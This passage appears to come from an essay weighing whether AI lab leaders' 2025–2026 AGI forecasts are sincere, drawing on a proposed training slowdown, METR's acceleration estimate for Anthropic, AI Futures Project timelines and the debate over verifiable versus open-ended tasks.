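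The leaders' behaviour in 2026 is harder to explain as fundraising. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed letting the government block risky training and making companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next. A company that only wanted to excite investors would be unlikely to propose such restrictions. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. He may be right, since large companies can afford inspections that would ruin a small one, but that doesn't show that the warnings are insincere.

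There is no known record of Wolfe endorsing either argument. His October 2025 remarks about OpenAI's losses show that he knew about the financial pressure, but he was talking about shopping and advertising, not AGI.

His view of the slowdown proposals hasn't been found either. The 16 October 2026 issue of his newsletter is headlined "AI safety alarm bells", with a second headline, "AI under the tree". Neither shows whether Wolfe himself was alarmed. His archive lists nine issues between then and 13 November, and the other main headlines are about companies and products, including Nvidia's chief executive leaving and OpenAI reaching a value of $1.25 trillion. None mentions AGI or that autumn's mathematical results, though the issues may cover them further down.

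### The forecasts in late 2026

Outside evaluators can help test the claim that leaders report what they see. One of them, METR, got access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. This is much better evidence than a chief executive's confidence, though readers have to take much of it on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

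Altman's "takeoff" also looks premature, because he announced it in June 2025, within METR's slower comparison period. OpenAI might have been ahead of Anthropic, but he offered no measurement to show it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its timelines in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). The update's forecasters all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. That is earlier than OpenAI's goal of March 2028, which no longer looks like wild salesmanship. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab, so their forecasts and METR's work aren't fully independent reasons to expect AGI soon.

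Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also expect AI to improve rapidly, but in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) they argue that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work that can be verified and on open-ended work. The reinforcement learning behind reasoning models helps explain this, because it needs a way to tell which attempts to reward. A program can check mathematics and code, but there is no correct answer to check a business strategy against, and it may take years to find out whether the strategy was any good.

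80,000 Hours replies that judging a strategy is easier than inventing one, so AI systems can grade each other's attempts. It adds that models are already improving at this kind of work, from a lower starting point. Wiblin was impressed by the evidence of acceleration in 2026 but found it less decisive than it first looked, partly because of the gap between AI performance on clean tests and on messy work. If that gap persists, AI could transform mathematics and programming without meeting OpenAI's definition of AGI.

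80,000 Hours estimates that spending on computing power and research can't keep growing at its present rate much beyond 2030. By then, either AI will be doing enough of the research to sustain progress itself, or progress will slow down. Amodei's forecast can be checked sooner, because in January 2025 he expected "powerful capabilities" within two to three years, or by January 2028.
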